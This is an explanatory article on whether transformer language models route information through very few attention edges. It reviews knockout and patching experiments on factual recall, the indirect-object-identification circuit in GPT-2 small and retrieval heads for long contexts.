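# Sparse attention bridges in language models: whether information is routed through very few attention edges

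## Attention edges and the claim that few of them matter

A sparse attention bridge is a hypothetical small set of connections inside a language model through which a particular piece of information reaches the model's answer. For example, to complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to move information about the first two words to the end of the sentence, where it makes the prediction. In a transformer, the design used by GPT-2, Llama and almost all current language models, only attention can move information between words, and it has tens of thousands of separate connections even for a short sentence.

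Interpretability researchers disagree about how many attention edges matter for any one answer. On the sparse-routing view, a given fact or instruction reaches the answer through very few edges, and cutting them destroys the answer. On the distributed-routing view, the information travels through many edges at once, some of them redundant, so no single edge is essential.

"Sparse attention bridge" is a label for the sparse-routing hypothesis and apparently not an established technical term. The paper title with the closest wording is probably *Post-Boundary Bridge* (2026), which is about a model design question, whether local attention must go global between global layers. "Bridge" also has two unrelated uses in related research. In work on multi-hop questions, a bridge entity is the unstated middle term, as Steven Spielberg is in "Where was the director of *Jaws* born?". In work on training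 models with mostly zero weights, "bridges" are trained connections that link such a model, layer by layer, to an ordinary dense one.

### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("Washington" may be split into "Wash" and "ington"). It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and keeps one vector for every position in the text. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2 and one often studied in this field, each vector has 1,600 numbers.

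The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. Each layer contains an attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer (short for multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network of the ordinary kind), and each sublayer adds its output to the vector already there. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write this as

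$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what attention adds and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the MLP adds. (The equation leaves out bias terms and normalisation.) The running sum at a position is its residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds to it stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position of the prompt into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, which for GPT-2 means about 50,000 tokens.

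The MLP sublayer reads the vector at one position and adds to it, without access to the vectors at other positions. The attention sublayer has several heads that run in parallel, 25 per layer in GPT-2 XL. Each head takes information from the vectors at other positions and adds it to the vector at the current position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same division, in which MLP layers process information within a position and attention layers move it between positions.

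Elhage and colleagues consider a "zero-layer" transformer, which has no attention and can predict the next token only from the current one. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but not much more. Adding MLPs without attention would not let it use earlier tokens. At the end of the Beats Music sentence, such a model's prediction would depend on the word "by" and perhaps its position, so it would be the same for any company as the subject. Geva and colleagues conclude that attention must carry any critical information that passes between positions.

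### One entry of one attention matrix

Each head computes, for every position, how much to take from that position and from each earlier one. It multiplies the vector at the reading position by a learned matrix to get a query, and the vector at each source position by another learned matrix to get a key. The dot product of a query and a key is the score for that pair of positions. Written for all positions at once, with the vectors stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$, head $h$ in layer $\ell$ computes

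$$A^{\ell,h} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(X^{\ell-1}W_Q^{\ell,h})(X^{\ell-1}W_K^{\ell,h})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a query vector, which is 1,600 / 25 = 64 in GPT-2 XL. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides each result by the row's total, so the weights in a row are nonnegative and add up to one. The entry $M_{rc}$ of the causal mask $M$ is zero where the source position $c$ is at or before the reading position $r$, and minus infinity where $c$ comes later. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, later positions get zero weight.

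The weights then determine what moves. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set it out, a head transforms each source vector by a value matrix $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$, multiplies the result by the weight, and adds everything up. Summing over heads gives the attention term of the layer:

$$a_r^{\ell} = \sum_{h}\sum_{c \le r} A^{\ell,h}_{rc}\; x_c^{\ell-1} W_V^{\ell,h} W_O^{\ell,h}$$

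An attention edge is one entry $A^{\ell,h}_{rc}$ of one head's attention matrix, identified by its layer, head, reading position and source position. Geva and colleagues treat a cell of the matrix as a weighted edge in this sense, and Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, build a graph from the same four coordinates. A position pair is coarser because it combines the edges of all heads between one reading position and one source position.

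An edge's weight is a poor measure of what the edge delivers, because the formula multiplies the weight by the transformed source vector (the value vector), which may be tiny. Manvi and Tajreen therefore rank edges by weight times the length of the value vector. An edge can also carry information about words other than the one at its source. By layer 30, the vector at "Music" has had 29 layers to take in information from "Beats", so a later edge from "Music" to the end of the prompt can deliver information about both words.

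### Blocking edges and replacing activations

Attention knockout uses the mask to cut chosen edges. To stop position $r$ from attending to position $c$, the experimenter sets $M_{rc}$ to minus infinity before the softmax, just as the causal mask does for later text. The experimenter then runs the model and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. Suppose a row of weights is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Blocking the first source changes the row to 0, 0.6 and 0.4, because the softmax still makes the row add up to one. Manvi and Tajreen set weights to zero and rescale the rest, which has the same effect. In a 2023 student project on the forum LessWrong, cozyfractal and a co-author set weights to zero after the softmax without rescaling, so the example row would become 0, 0.3 and 0.2 and the head would deliver less in total.

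Experimenters rarely cut one edge at a time. Geva and colleagues block attention between a pair of positions in every head across a window of neighbouring layers, nine for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They found that blocking attention from the last position to the subject could reduce the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Later work also cuts many edges at once. *Instruction Anchor* (2026), which studies models that combine text with other kinds of input, blocks attention in all heads across a window of three layers. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) lists ten different blocks for prompts that offer labelled options, each applied to every head in a window of layers. One stops an option's marker from attending to the option's description, another stops it from attending to the question, and other kinds of cuts in the same layers serve as controls.

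Activation patching runs a model on one prompt and replaces an activation with the one saved at the same place during a run on another prompt. The change in the output shows how much the answer depends on what differs between the two prompts at that place. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Patching between these prompts can find the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while everything the prompts share stays constant.

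Edges are necessary for a prediction if removing them ruins it, and sufficient if they preserve it when all other edges are removed. Neither property implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two imaginary circuits (a circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour). In the first, component C needs input from both A and B, so breaking either ruins the output, and repairing only one when both are broken doesn't restore it. In the second, C works with input from either A or B, so repairing one restores the output, but breaking one does no visible harm. An experimenter who only broke one component at a time would wrongly conclude that neither A nor B contributes to the second circuit.

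Patching can run in two directions. Heimersheim and Nanda call it noising when the experimenter puts activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run, which tests whether the patched components are necessary for the answer. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run, which tests whether those components are sufficient to restore the answer. A component that can restore the answer may still need others to produce it. In their toy example, the model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words into "Prize". Patching only the neuron restores the answer because its clean activation already reflects the head's output, but the model would fail on the clean prompt without the head.

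### How many edges there are

Suppose a prompt has ten tokens. The first can read only itself, the second can read two positions, and so on up to ten, which makes 55 position pairs that the causal mask allows. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, hence 1,200 heads, and 55 × 1,200 = 66,000 edges. (Ten of the 55 pairs join a position to itself and move nothing across the text. Without them the total is 54,000.)

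Now suppose that two of the tokens name the subject, and block the last position's view of both in nine layers, as in the experiments of Geva and colleagues. That removes 2 × 9 × 25 = 450 edges. The size of this one cut depends a good deal on what one counts:

| Unit | Affected by the cut | In the whole model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position pairs | 2 | 55 | 3.6% |
| Layers | 9 | 48 | 19% |
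| Heads | 225 | 1,200 | 19% |
| Single edges | 450 | 66,000 | 0.7% |

The answer collapses when only 0.7% of the edges are removed, but that is still 450 edges. The knockout doesn't show whether the answer depends on just three of them or whether most of them contribute a little.

Percentages also shrink as prompts get longer and models get bigger, for reasons unrelated to routing. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 500,500 allowed pairs, or about 600 million edges in GPT-2 XL, and the same 450 edges would then be less than one in a million. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads according to the model list in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024), which gives about 282,000 edges for ten tokens. A small percentage on a long prompt is close to guaranteed, so it is weak evidence of sparse routing.

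Counting edges also distinguishes the routing hypothesis from "sparse attention" in its most common sense, a way to save computation. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that restrict each position to a budgeted subset of the earlier text, either single tokens or whole blocks. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) is closer to the hypothesis because it starts from the observation that in ordinary models, a very small number of tokens receive most of the attention weight. It found that Llama models still produced accurate output when each query was limited to its very few highest-scoring keys. But that result counts sources per query in each head, not edges across the whole model. If every head in GPT-2 XL kept just one source for each of ten positions, 12,000 edges would remain, 1,200 of them into the last position. Information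 could therefore be spread across the whole model even if every head were narrowly focused.

### What "few" can refer to

"Routing is sparse" can be a claim about position pairs, layers, heads or single edges, and the same model can look sparse by one of these measures but not by another. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) searched GPT-2 XL for the parts that a task needs. For indirect object identification, or IOI (completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary"), it kept attention in 28 of the 48 layers but only about 7.5 of 25 heads in each of them. For another task, it kept attention in exactly four layers, with all 25 heads in each. IOI therefore looks spread out by layers but fairly sparse by heads, while the other task looks sparse only by layers. Density can also vary with the unit counted within a single circuit. *Represented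 Is Not Computed* (2026) found attention routes that preserved most of a transformer's performance, and these made up 28% of the possible links between source and target positions but 20% of the candidate edges when each layer was counted separately.

A claim that few edges matter should specify whether those edges are necessary, sufficient, or the only set that would work. Uniqueness is the strongest of these claims and the easiest to assume without support. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to the common inference from "patching this set of components changes the behaviour" to "this set is *the* mechanism", because patching doesn't rule out other sets that may work equally well. Heimersheim and Nanda add that researchers who present a circuit usually don't claim to have found the smallest one. Necessity is also easy to overstate, because a knockout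 that cuts 450 edges together shows at most that the answer needs something among them, not that it needs each one.

Claims about heads and claims about edges also differ in scope. A head is part of the model and exists whatever the prompt, whereas an edge connects two positions in a particular text. A claim about edges across many prompts therefore has to describe them by role, such as "from the last token of the subject to the last position". Each prompt could use only a handful of edges even if a thousand prompts together used most of the model's heads. Claims about heads tend to cover many prompts. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* claims that retrieving information from the context depends on a sparse set of heads. Removing 50 of them from Qwen3-8B reduced a text-overlap score from 0.401 to zero, while arithmetic and recall of stored facts stayed at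 their normal level. This is good evidence that those heads matter for retrieval in general, but it doesn't show how many edges any one retrieval uses.

### The two views in their holders' words

Few researchers who argue for sparsity have claimed that information passes through only a handful of individual edges. Geva and colleagues define "critical attention edges" as edges whose blocking severely degrades the prediction, but their evidence concerns pairs of positions in a band of layers. Others count heads, and *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) collects several such statements, including Todd and colleagues' (2024) finding that "a small number" of heads "transport a compact representation of the demonstrated task", meaning a task that the prompt conveys by examples. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) attributes to five heads in Gemma-3-27B most of the transfer of rhyme information from the last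 word of a line to the line break after it.

Manvi and Tajreen come closest to the literal claim. From one run of the model, they pick out a set of edges that lead back from the answer, averaging between about 60 and 195 edges depending on task and model, and switch them off. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, this lowered the score for preferring the right name over the wrong one by 5.30, compared with 0.13 for random sets of the same size. The comparison somewhat favors the chosen edges because, as Manvi and Tajreen point out, switching them off removes far more attention weight than switching off a random set. They have not measured how much of the gap comes from this. They also do not claim that every edge in the set is necessary.

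*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a small one-head transformer that solves two-digit addition in a "highly diffused manner", with information about each token dispersed over all positions. The LessWrong project raised the possibility of redundancy in longer texts. In a code-completion prompt for Pythia-2.8B, most single tokens in the relevant definitions had only weak connections, and cozyfractal and the co-author suggest that none of them was crucial alone. The exception was the name of the variable that the model had to supply.

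In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for minimal sets of layers through which the vector at a name such as "Angela Merkel" must pass before the model can complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They found that these paths are "not unique" in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For most facts, at least one alternative set of layers also works, usually a deeper and longer one. They also call the paths "often sparse", since each skips many layers, so their finding counts against uniqueness but not against the claim that few layers are needed. Because they studied layers at the position of the name rather than attention edges, the result bears more on how a model assembles a fact than on how the fact gets to the end of the sentence.

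## The case for few routes in recalling facts

The best-known evidence for sparse routing concerns facts that a model learned in training and recalls from a short prompt. Most of it goes back to the attention-knockout experiments of Geva and colleagues, who wanted to know which earlier words the last position must attend to, and in which layers, for the model to complete a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by".

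They took their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset whose statements each combine a subject ("Beats Music"), a relation ("is owned by") and an attribute ("Apple"). They kept only the prompts that a model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J, so their results are about successful recall. They then blocked the last position's attention to one group of tokens at a time, within a window of layers that they moved through the model.

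### Subject words and relation words

Blocking the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35–45%, with the greatest effect in earlier layers. Subject information moved in the same range of layers whether the subject came first in the sentence or later.

The 60% figure is somewhat inflated because models like GPT-2 rely heavily on the first position in the text, whatever word is there, and in many of these prompts that position belongs to the subject. When Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment without blocking the first position, the two peaks remained, but blocking the rest of the subject lowered the predicted token's probability by at most 40%, which is probably a better estimate of what the subject's own information contributes. Even a 60% drop might not change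 the model's answer, because a token whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.2 may still be the most likely one.

A further test on GPT-2 XL blocked every subject token except one. Leaving the last subject token ("Music" in the example) open usually preserved the prediction, while leaving only an earlier one open typically cut its probability by 50–100%. This makes sense because, under the causal mask, the last subject token is the only one of them that can attend to the whole subject. So within the blocked window, most of the subject information the model needs seems to pass between a single pair of positions. In GPT-2 XL, that pair accounts for 225 edges across nine layers, or about 0.3% of the 66,000 in a ten-token prompt.

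### From subject to attribute in three steps

Geva and colleagues explain this pattern with a three-step mechanism.

In the first step, early MLP sublayers enrich the vector at "Music" with facts about Beats Music. To see what such a vector contains, the experimenters converted it into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, as the model does after its final layer. They measured what share of the top 50 tokens also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the subject's raw token vectors in GPT-2 XL, the best token averaged 19%. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP sublayers at the last subject token lowered the share by about 88%, while switching off attention there lowered it by less than 30%. For Beats Music, part of the MLP output in layer 20 favored tokens such as "Apple", "iPod" and "cloud".

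In the second step, the relation reaches the last position. A gradient analysis of the Beats Music prompt, which estimates how much each position's vector influences the output, fits this. The vector at "owned" has influence in the first few layers, and after that its influence seems to have moved to the last position, "by". The vector there then encodes, roughly, that the output should be an owner.

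The third step is attribute extraction. Attention heads in the upper layers use the vector at "by" to form a query, read the enriched vector at "Music", and write "Apple" into the last position's residual stream. When Geva and colleagues detected extraction, the right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector and first in the attention output, so the heads do more than copy the top item. Extraction also depends on enrichment. It became up to 50% less frequent when they gave the upper attention layers subject vectors from early layers.

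If this account is right, we should expect the information to cross between positions through few attention edges. Once knowledge about the subject has collected at one position and the relation at another, the model mainly needs to connect the two. But this covers only the last step. The vector at "Music" also has to include information from "Beats", and a count of edges into the last position leaves out the edges that bring it there.

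### How often attention supplies the answer

To test the third step, Geva and colleagues looked at what attention adds to the last position in each layer and asked which token it favors most. Let $a_N^{\ell}$ be the attention output at the last position $N$ in layer $\ell$, $E$ the matrix that turns a vector into token scores, and $t^*$ the token that the model finally predicts. An extraction event occurs in layer $\ell$ if

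$$\arg\max\left(E\,a_N^{\ell}\right) = t^*$$

The extraction rate is the share of prompts with such an event in at least one layer. The researchers measured it again while limiting what the last position could attend to:

| What the last position can attend to | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Everything except itself | 39.4% | 46.7% |
| Everything except the last subject token | 37.7% | 41.1% |
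| Everything except the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Only itself and the whole subject | 42.1% | 44.4% |
| Only itself and the last subject token | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Only itself | 32.9% | 24.8% |

The GPT-2 XL column supports the sparse-routing view. When the last position can read only itself and the last subject token, it still reaches 44.4%, nearly two thirds of the normal rate and 14 points higher than when it can read everything except the subject. Adding the rest of the subject doesn't help. The GPT-J column supports the view less clearly, because the same two sources keep less than half of the normal rate and the other subject tokens add almost ten points.

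The drop from 68.2% to 44.4% is harder to interpret. Stopping the last position from attending to itself leaves every other word visible, yet it lowers the rate to 39.4%. In later knockout experiments, the same cut had little effect on the answer's probability in transformers. Extraction events therefore seem easy to disturb, so comparing cuts with each other is safer than comparing each with the uncut model. The 32.9% rate when the last position sees only itself is also suspiciously high. Some information may have leaked through layers that weren't blocked, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge, or the final word may sometimes be enough for a good guess.

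Even without any blocking, about 32% of the GPT-2 XL prompts have no extraction event, meaning that no single layer's attention puts the answer first, although the model answers all of them correctly. The answer may come from an MLP sublayer (MLP sublayers have an extraction rate of 31.3% by the same test) or from several weaker contributions that put the answer first only when added together.

### Two layers and 150 heads

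The same experiments give little support to the extreme view that a fact crosses on only one or two edges. In GPT-2 XL, extraction happens in an average of 2.15 layers per prompt. This average must include prompts with no extraction, because the corresponding average for MLP sublayers is 0.38, and it couldn't be below 1 if only prompts with extraction were counted. Dividing 2.15 by the share of prompts with extraction (0.682) gives about three layers for each of those prompts. Each layer has 25 heads, and the test doesn't show how many contributed. It also doesn't count layers that push the right answer up without ranking it first.

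Geva and colleagues then looked for heads whose weights store the connection between a subject and its attribute. One head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL, for example, links "iPod" with "Apple". They found a matching head for 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. The matches in GPT-2 XL involve 150 different heads, an eighth of the model's total, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

A model-wide "factual recall head" is therefore out of the question. But the 150 heads belong to many different facts, so the figure is compatible with each fact using only a few of them. The usage is also uneven, with seven heads that each extract the answer for at least 10% of the prompts. And since the search failed to find a matching head for most events, the number of heads behind a typical fact remains unknown. (The search used raw token vectors instead of the enriched ones that the heads actually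 read, so it may have missed some.)

### Mamba and newer transformers

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are old models with similar designs, so the pattern might have been specific to them. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) tested for it in Mamba, a design without ordinary attention. A Mamba layer reads the text in order and updates a fixed-size summary called a recurrent state. Its calculation can still be written as a matrix with one entry for each pair of positions, and setting an entry to zero cuts the link between the two. Endy and colleagues did this in windows of nine layers, on 672 CounterFact statements that all the models in their main comparison completed correctly.

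Subject information again reached the last position in the later middle layers in Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba, GPT-2, and several versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. The Mamba result is especially informative because Mamba's matrix doesn't go through a softmax, so cutting one entry leaves the others unchanged. The damage from blocking the subject in Mamba therefore can't simply be a side effect of redistributed attention weights.

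The rest of the pattern varied between models. GPT-2 depended on the relation words in very early layers, while the Mamba models depended on them in late layers. Nearly all the transformers relied strongly on the first position, but none of the Mamba models did. In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, blocking the last token's link to itself in the final layers unexpectedly made the right answer much more likely, often close to certain. Endy and colleagues have no explanation for this, but it shows that a knockout can change a probability for reasons other than missing information.

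Endy and colleagues also blocked the subject's link to the last position for some features at a time, grouped by how quickly each feature in a Mamba layer forgets earlier text. Blocking the slowest-forgetting third did nearly as much damage as blocking all features, while blocking the fastest-forgetting third did almost none. So there may be some sparsity within a link too, although they call this part of the evidence correlational.

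False answers can also come with a strong flow from the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) compares the size of the signal that attention carries from the subject to the last token in LLaMA-3-8B. In the middle layers, the signal is large for correct answers and for false answers that rest on something the model associates with the subject. It is consistently smaller for false answers without such an association. These measurements don't involve blocking attention, but they suggest that the route carries whatever the model has learned to connect with a name.

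### Other languages and other ways of storing facts

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) ran the knockouts on XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5 in languages including Spanish, Turkish, Russian and Arabic. It again found late flow from the subject in all three models, with fairly similar curves across languages.

The order of relation first and subject second did not hold in XGLM, EuroLLM or mT5. In XGLM, the non-subject words mattered most in early layers but stayed important to the end. In EuroLLM and mT5, their importance peaked once early and again late. Patching experiments point to a possible reason for the late peak in EuroLLM. Fierro and colleagues inserted the last position's vector from an English prompt into a prompt in another language, and found that the vector encodes the relation first and the output language only later. A multilingual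 model has to determine which language to answer in, so it may need the surrounding words for longer.

Extraction also changed in XGLM and EuroLLM, where MLP sublayers did much of it for most languages, although attention still dominated in English. Fierro and colleagues checked whether the MLPs were only passing on what attention had already extracted, and found that they mostly weren't. So attention may sometimes deliver information that the model turns into an answer only after it arrives.

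The first step also varies between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models and found the familiar dependence on early MLPs in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention at the last subject token mattered more. They switched off whole sublayers, so they didn't measure how many edges were involved. But if recall depends more on early attention at the subject, information may have to move between positions before the step Geva and colleagues studied, in which it moves from the subject to the last position. Counting edges into the last position would then be a less complete measure of how sparse the whole process is in Qwen.

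### Facts that change with the year

The most detailed test on newer models is in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* by Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026). They used prompts like "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the correct answer changes with the year (Real Madrid for 2010, Juventus for 2020). They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-3-8B and a DeepSeek model distilled into Llama. They kept only cases in which a model correctly gave different answers for at least two different years.

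One of their experiments comes much closer to removing single edges than a window knockout does. For every head, they measured how much its attention from the last position to the last subject token changes when the relation changes, compared with when the year changes. They used one set of facts to select the 10% of heads most sensitive to the relation, then tested those heads on another set. In the test, they removed only what the selected heads carry from the last subject token to the last position. For a given prompt, this removes one edge per selected head, or about 100 edges at most in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads.

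This changed the model's top answer in 63% of the prompts for Llama, 67% for DeepSeek and 52% for each of the other two. Removing random edges with matched contributions from the same layers changed it in 8–12%. The matching avoids the imbalance in Manvi and Tajreen's comparison. Removing the edges most sensitive to the year changed only 2–5% of answers. Niwa and colleagues also chose the edges without measuring their effect on the answer, which makes the result more impressive.

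The year, however, takes two routes. Blocking attention showed that information about the year moves to the subject tokens in early to middle layers, and also directly to the last position from the middle layers onward. To compare the routes, Niwa and colleagues blocked attention to the year at all layers except from the subject tokens, the last position, or both. They measured how strongly the model preferred the right answer to the answer for another year. The gains from allowing each route alone added up to within 5% of the gain from allowing both in three models, and to 7% below it in DeepSeek. Both routes helped in 73–82% of the prompts where at least one did.

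How much each route contributes depends on the relation. The route through the subject contributed 64–75% of the combined effect for questions about who held a political or other office, but only 20–46% for questions about membership of a sports team. The two routes together reproduced 69–90% of the effect of letting every position read the year, so other positions carry some of the information. This is mixed evidence for the sparse-routing view. Two routes are few, but either one alone often carries useful information, so they are mildly redundant.

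The direct route apparently carries a signal that the MLPs at the last position must still turn into an answer. When Niwa and colleagues transferred only this signal from one year's run to another's, it restored 37–49% of the preference for the right answer if those MLPs could respond, but at most 1% if they were held fixed.

These results all come from a single prompt format in English. The researchers did not test larger models, because the interventions take about 150 times as many runs as ordinary prediction.

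### Hybrid models

The subject route also becomes much less important when the prompt contains the answer. Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, gave Llama-2 and Phi-2 a question along with a short passage stating the answer. Blocking attention to the subject in the question reduced the answer's probability by less than 5%, while blocking attention to the answer word in the passage reduced it by 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2. A result about facts in the prompt is therefore weak evidence about recall from memory, and vice versa.

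This limits what hybrid models can contribute, because the 2026 studies of them mainly test facts given in the prompt. Hybrids are relevant to sparse routing because most of their layers are recurrent, like Mamba's, and only a few use ordinary attention. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a small dictionary or list, then deleted one of the model's two kinds of memory. The models kept 64–98% of their accuracy in looking up an item when only the attention memory was left, and none when only the recurrent memory was left. Exact lookup therefore still depended on attention, even in models where attention is scarce.

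Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, narrowed this down to particular layers. Qwen3.5-9B has attention in 8 of its 32 layers. They gave it eight pairs such as "mango=wood", asked for one of the values, and cut the network off after each layer in turn. Accuracy stayed at chance until they included layer 19, an attention layer, which raised it 67% of the way to the full model's accuracy. Scores on six knowledge benchmarks instead improved gradually with depth. Those benchmarks test more than recall, but the contrast gives no reason to assume that a stored fact becomes available as abruptly as one from the prompt.

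Layer 19 is not indispensable either. When Zeng and colleagues removed the output of the recurrent layers just before it, its attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers compensated. In the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, the corresponding cut reduced accuracy to 13%. *The Key Handoff* (2026) reports a route that uses no attention edges. In four hybrids, recurrent layers after the last attention layer could retrieve a fact from their own memory.

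Knockouts are also harder here. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) points out that the recurrent layers in Qwen3.5-2B combine all earlier tokens into one state, so there is no single edge to remove. The full three-step account therefore remains untested in these models.

### What a defender of sparse routing can claim

The late flow from the subject to the last position is the part of the pattern that has held up best. It appeared in older and newer transformers, in several languages, and in Mamba. The timing of the relation varied, as did the sublayers that store the fact or extract the answer. The case for sparse routing is therefore strongest if it relies only on this late flow and leaves the rest of the three-step account open.

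When a model recalls a one-step fact from memory, much of the answer depends on what the last position reads from the last subject token. The edges between these two positions are far from interchangeable. In experiments by Niwa and colleagues, removing a tenth of them changed more than half of the answers, while removing matched random edges changed about one in ten. That tenth is a share of the edges between two positions, not of all the edges in the prompt, so its small size isn't an artefact of prompt length. These results support the fairly strong claim that one-step recall depends on a specific minority of the edges between the two positions, probably dozens rather than one or two.

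## The case for few routes in tasks that use the prompt

Many prompts contain the answer, or an instruction for working it out, so the model has to find that information in the text instead of recalling a fact. Most of the evidence for sparse routing in these tasks is about attention heads. Researchers have found small groups of heads that pick out a name, copy a hidden sentence or carry an instruction, and removing these heads harms performance far more than removing others. A few recent experiments test single heads or the edges inside them.

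### How GPT-2 small finds Mary

The classic example is the circuit for the IOI task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, finds the missing name in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A simple rule gives the right answer: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

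Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on the same sentence with three unrelated names, but let the change reach only chosen later components, such as the final token scores or another head's queries. If this shrank the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John", the head mattered through that path. They found these types of heads:

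| Head type | Position it writes to | Token it mainly reads | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | a record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | where the name occurred before |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | the same signal, by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | a change to the name movers' queries that steers them away from "John" |
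| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | a higher score for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | a lower score for "Mary" |

There are also eight backup heads, which take over the copying if the name movers are missing.

The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues altered the position information from the duplicate-token and induction heads, the score gap fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The name movers then give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average and copy whatever name they attend to.

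The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads (18%). Since each head matters only at a particular position, Wang and colleagues also give the circuit's size as 1.1% of all combinations of a head and a position. Each combination includes every edge through which the head reads at that position, so the circuit has more than 26 edges.

To test whether the circuit is sufficient, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the score gap, and a version with about half the heads did roughly as well. But they left the MLP sublayers on throughout, and the model can't do the task without them. The circuit is also incomplete. When they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model most differently, they found some for which the two score gaps differed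 by 87% of the original gap. So 26 heads can produce most of the score gap, but the full model has other ways of producing it.

### Heads that copy from long texts

In a long document, the relevant words may be tens of thousands of tokens away. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that fetch them. They hid a short sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that the sentence answers. They count a head as copying a token if the token it attends to most is part of the needle and is also the token that the model is generating. The head's retrieval score is

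$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and call any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head.

By this standard, 3–6% of heads were retrieval heads in models from four families (Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral), while 45–73% never copied anything. Masking the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50. Masking 50 random heads had much less effect, but this is a weak control because around half of all heads have no part in copying. A stricter control would match the two sets of heads by how much they contribute overall, as Niwa and colleagues did for recalled facts.

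Different heads also copy different parts of the text. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads copied something in every test, while weaker ones responded only to certain phrases. For a needle about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, some heads copied the words about the sandwich and others the words about the park. As Wu and colleagues masked more heads, the model first left out parts of the answer and only later made things up. Copying one word may therefore take fewer heads than copying a whole sentence.

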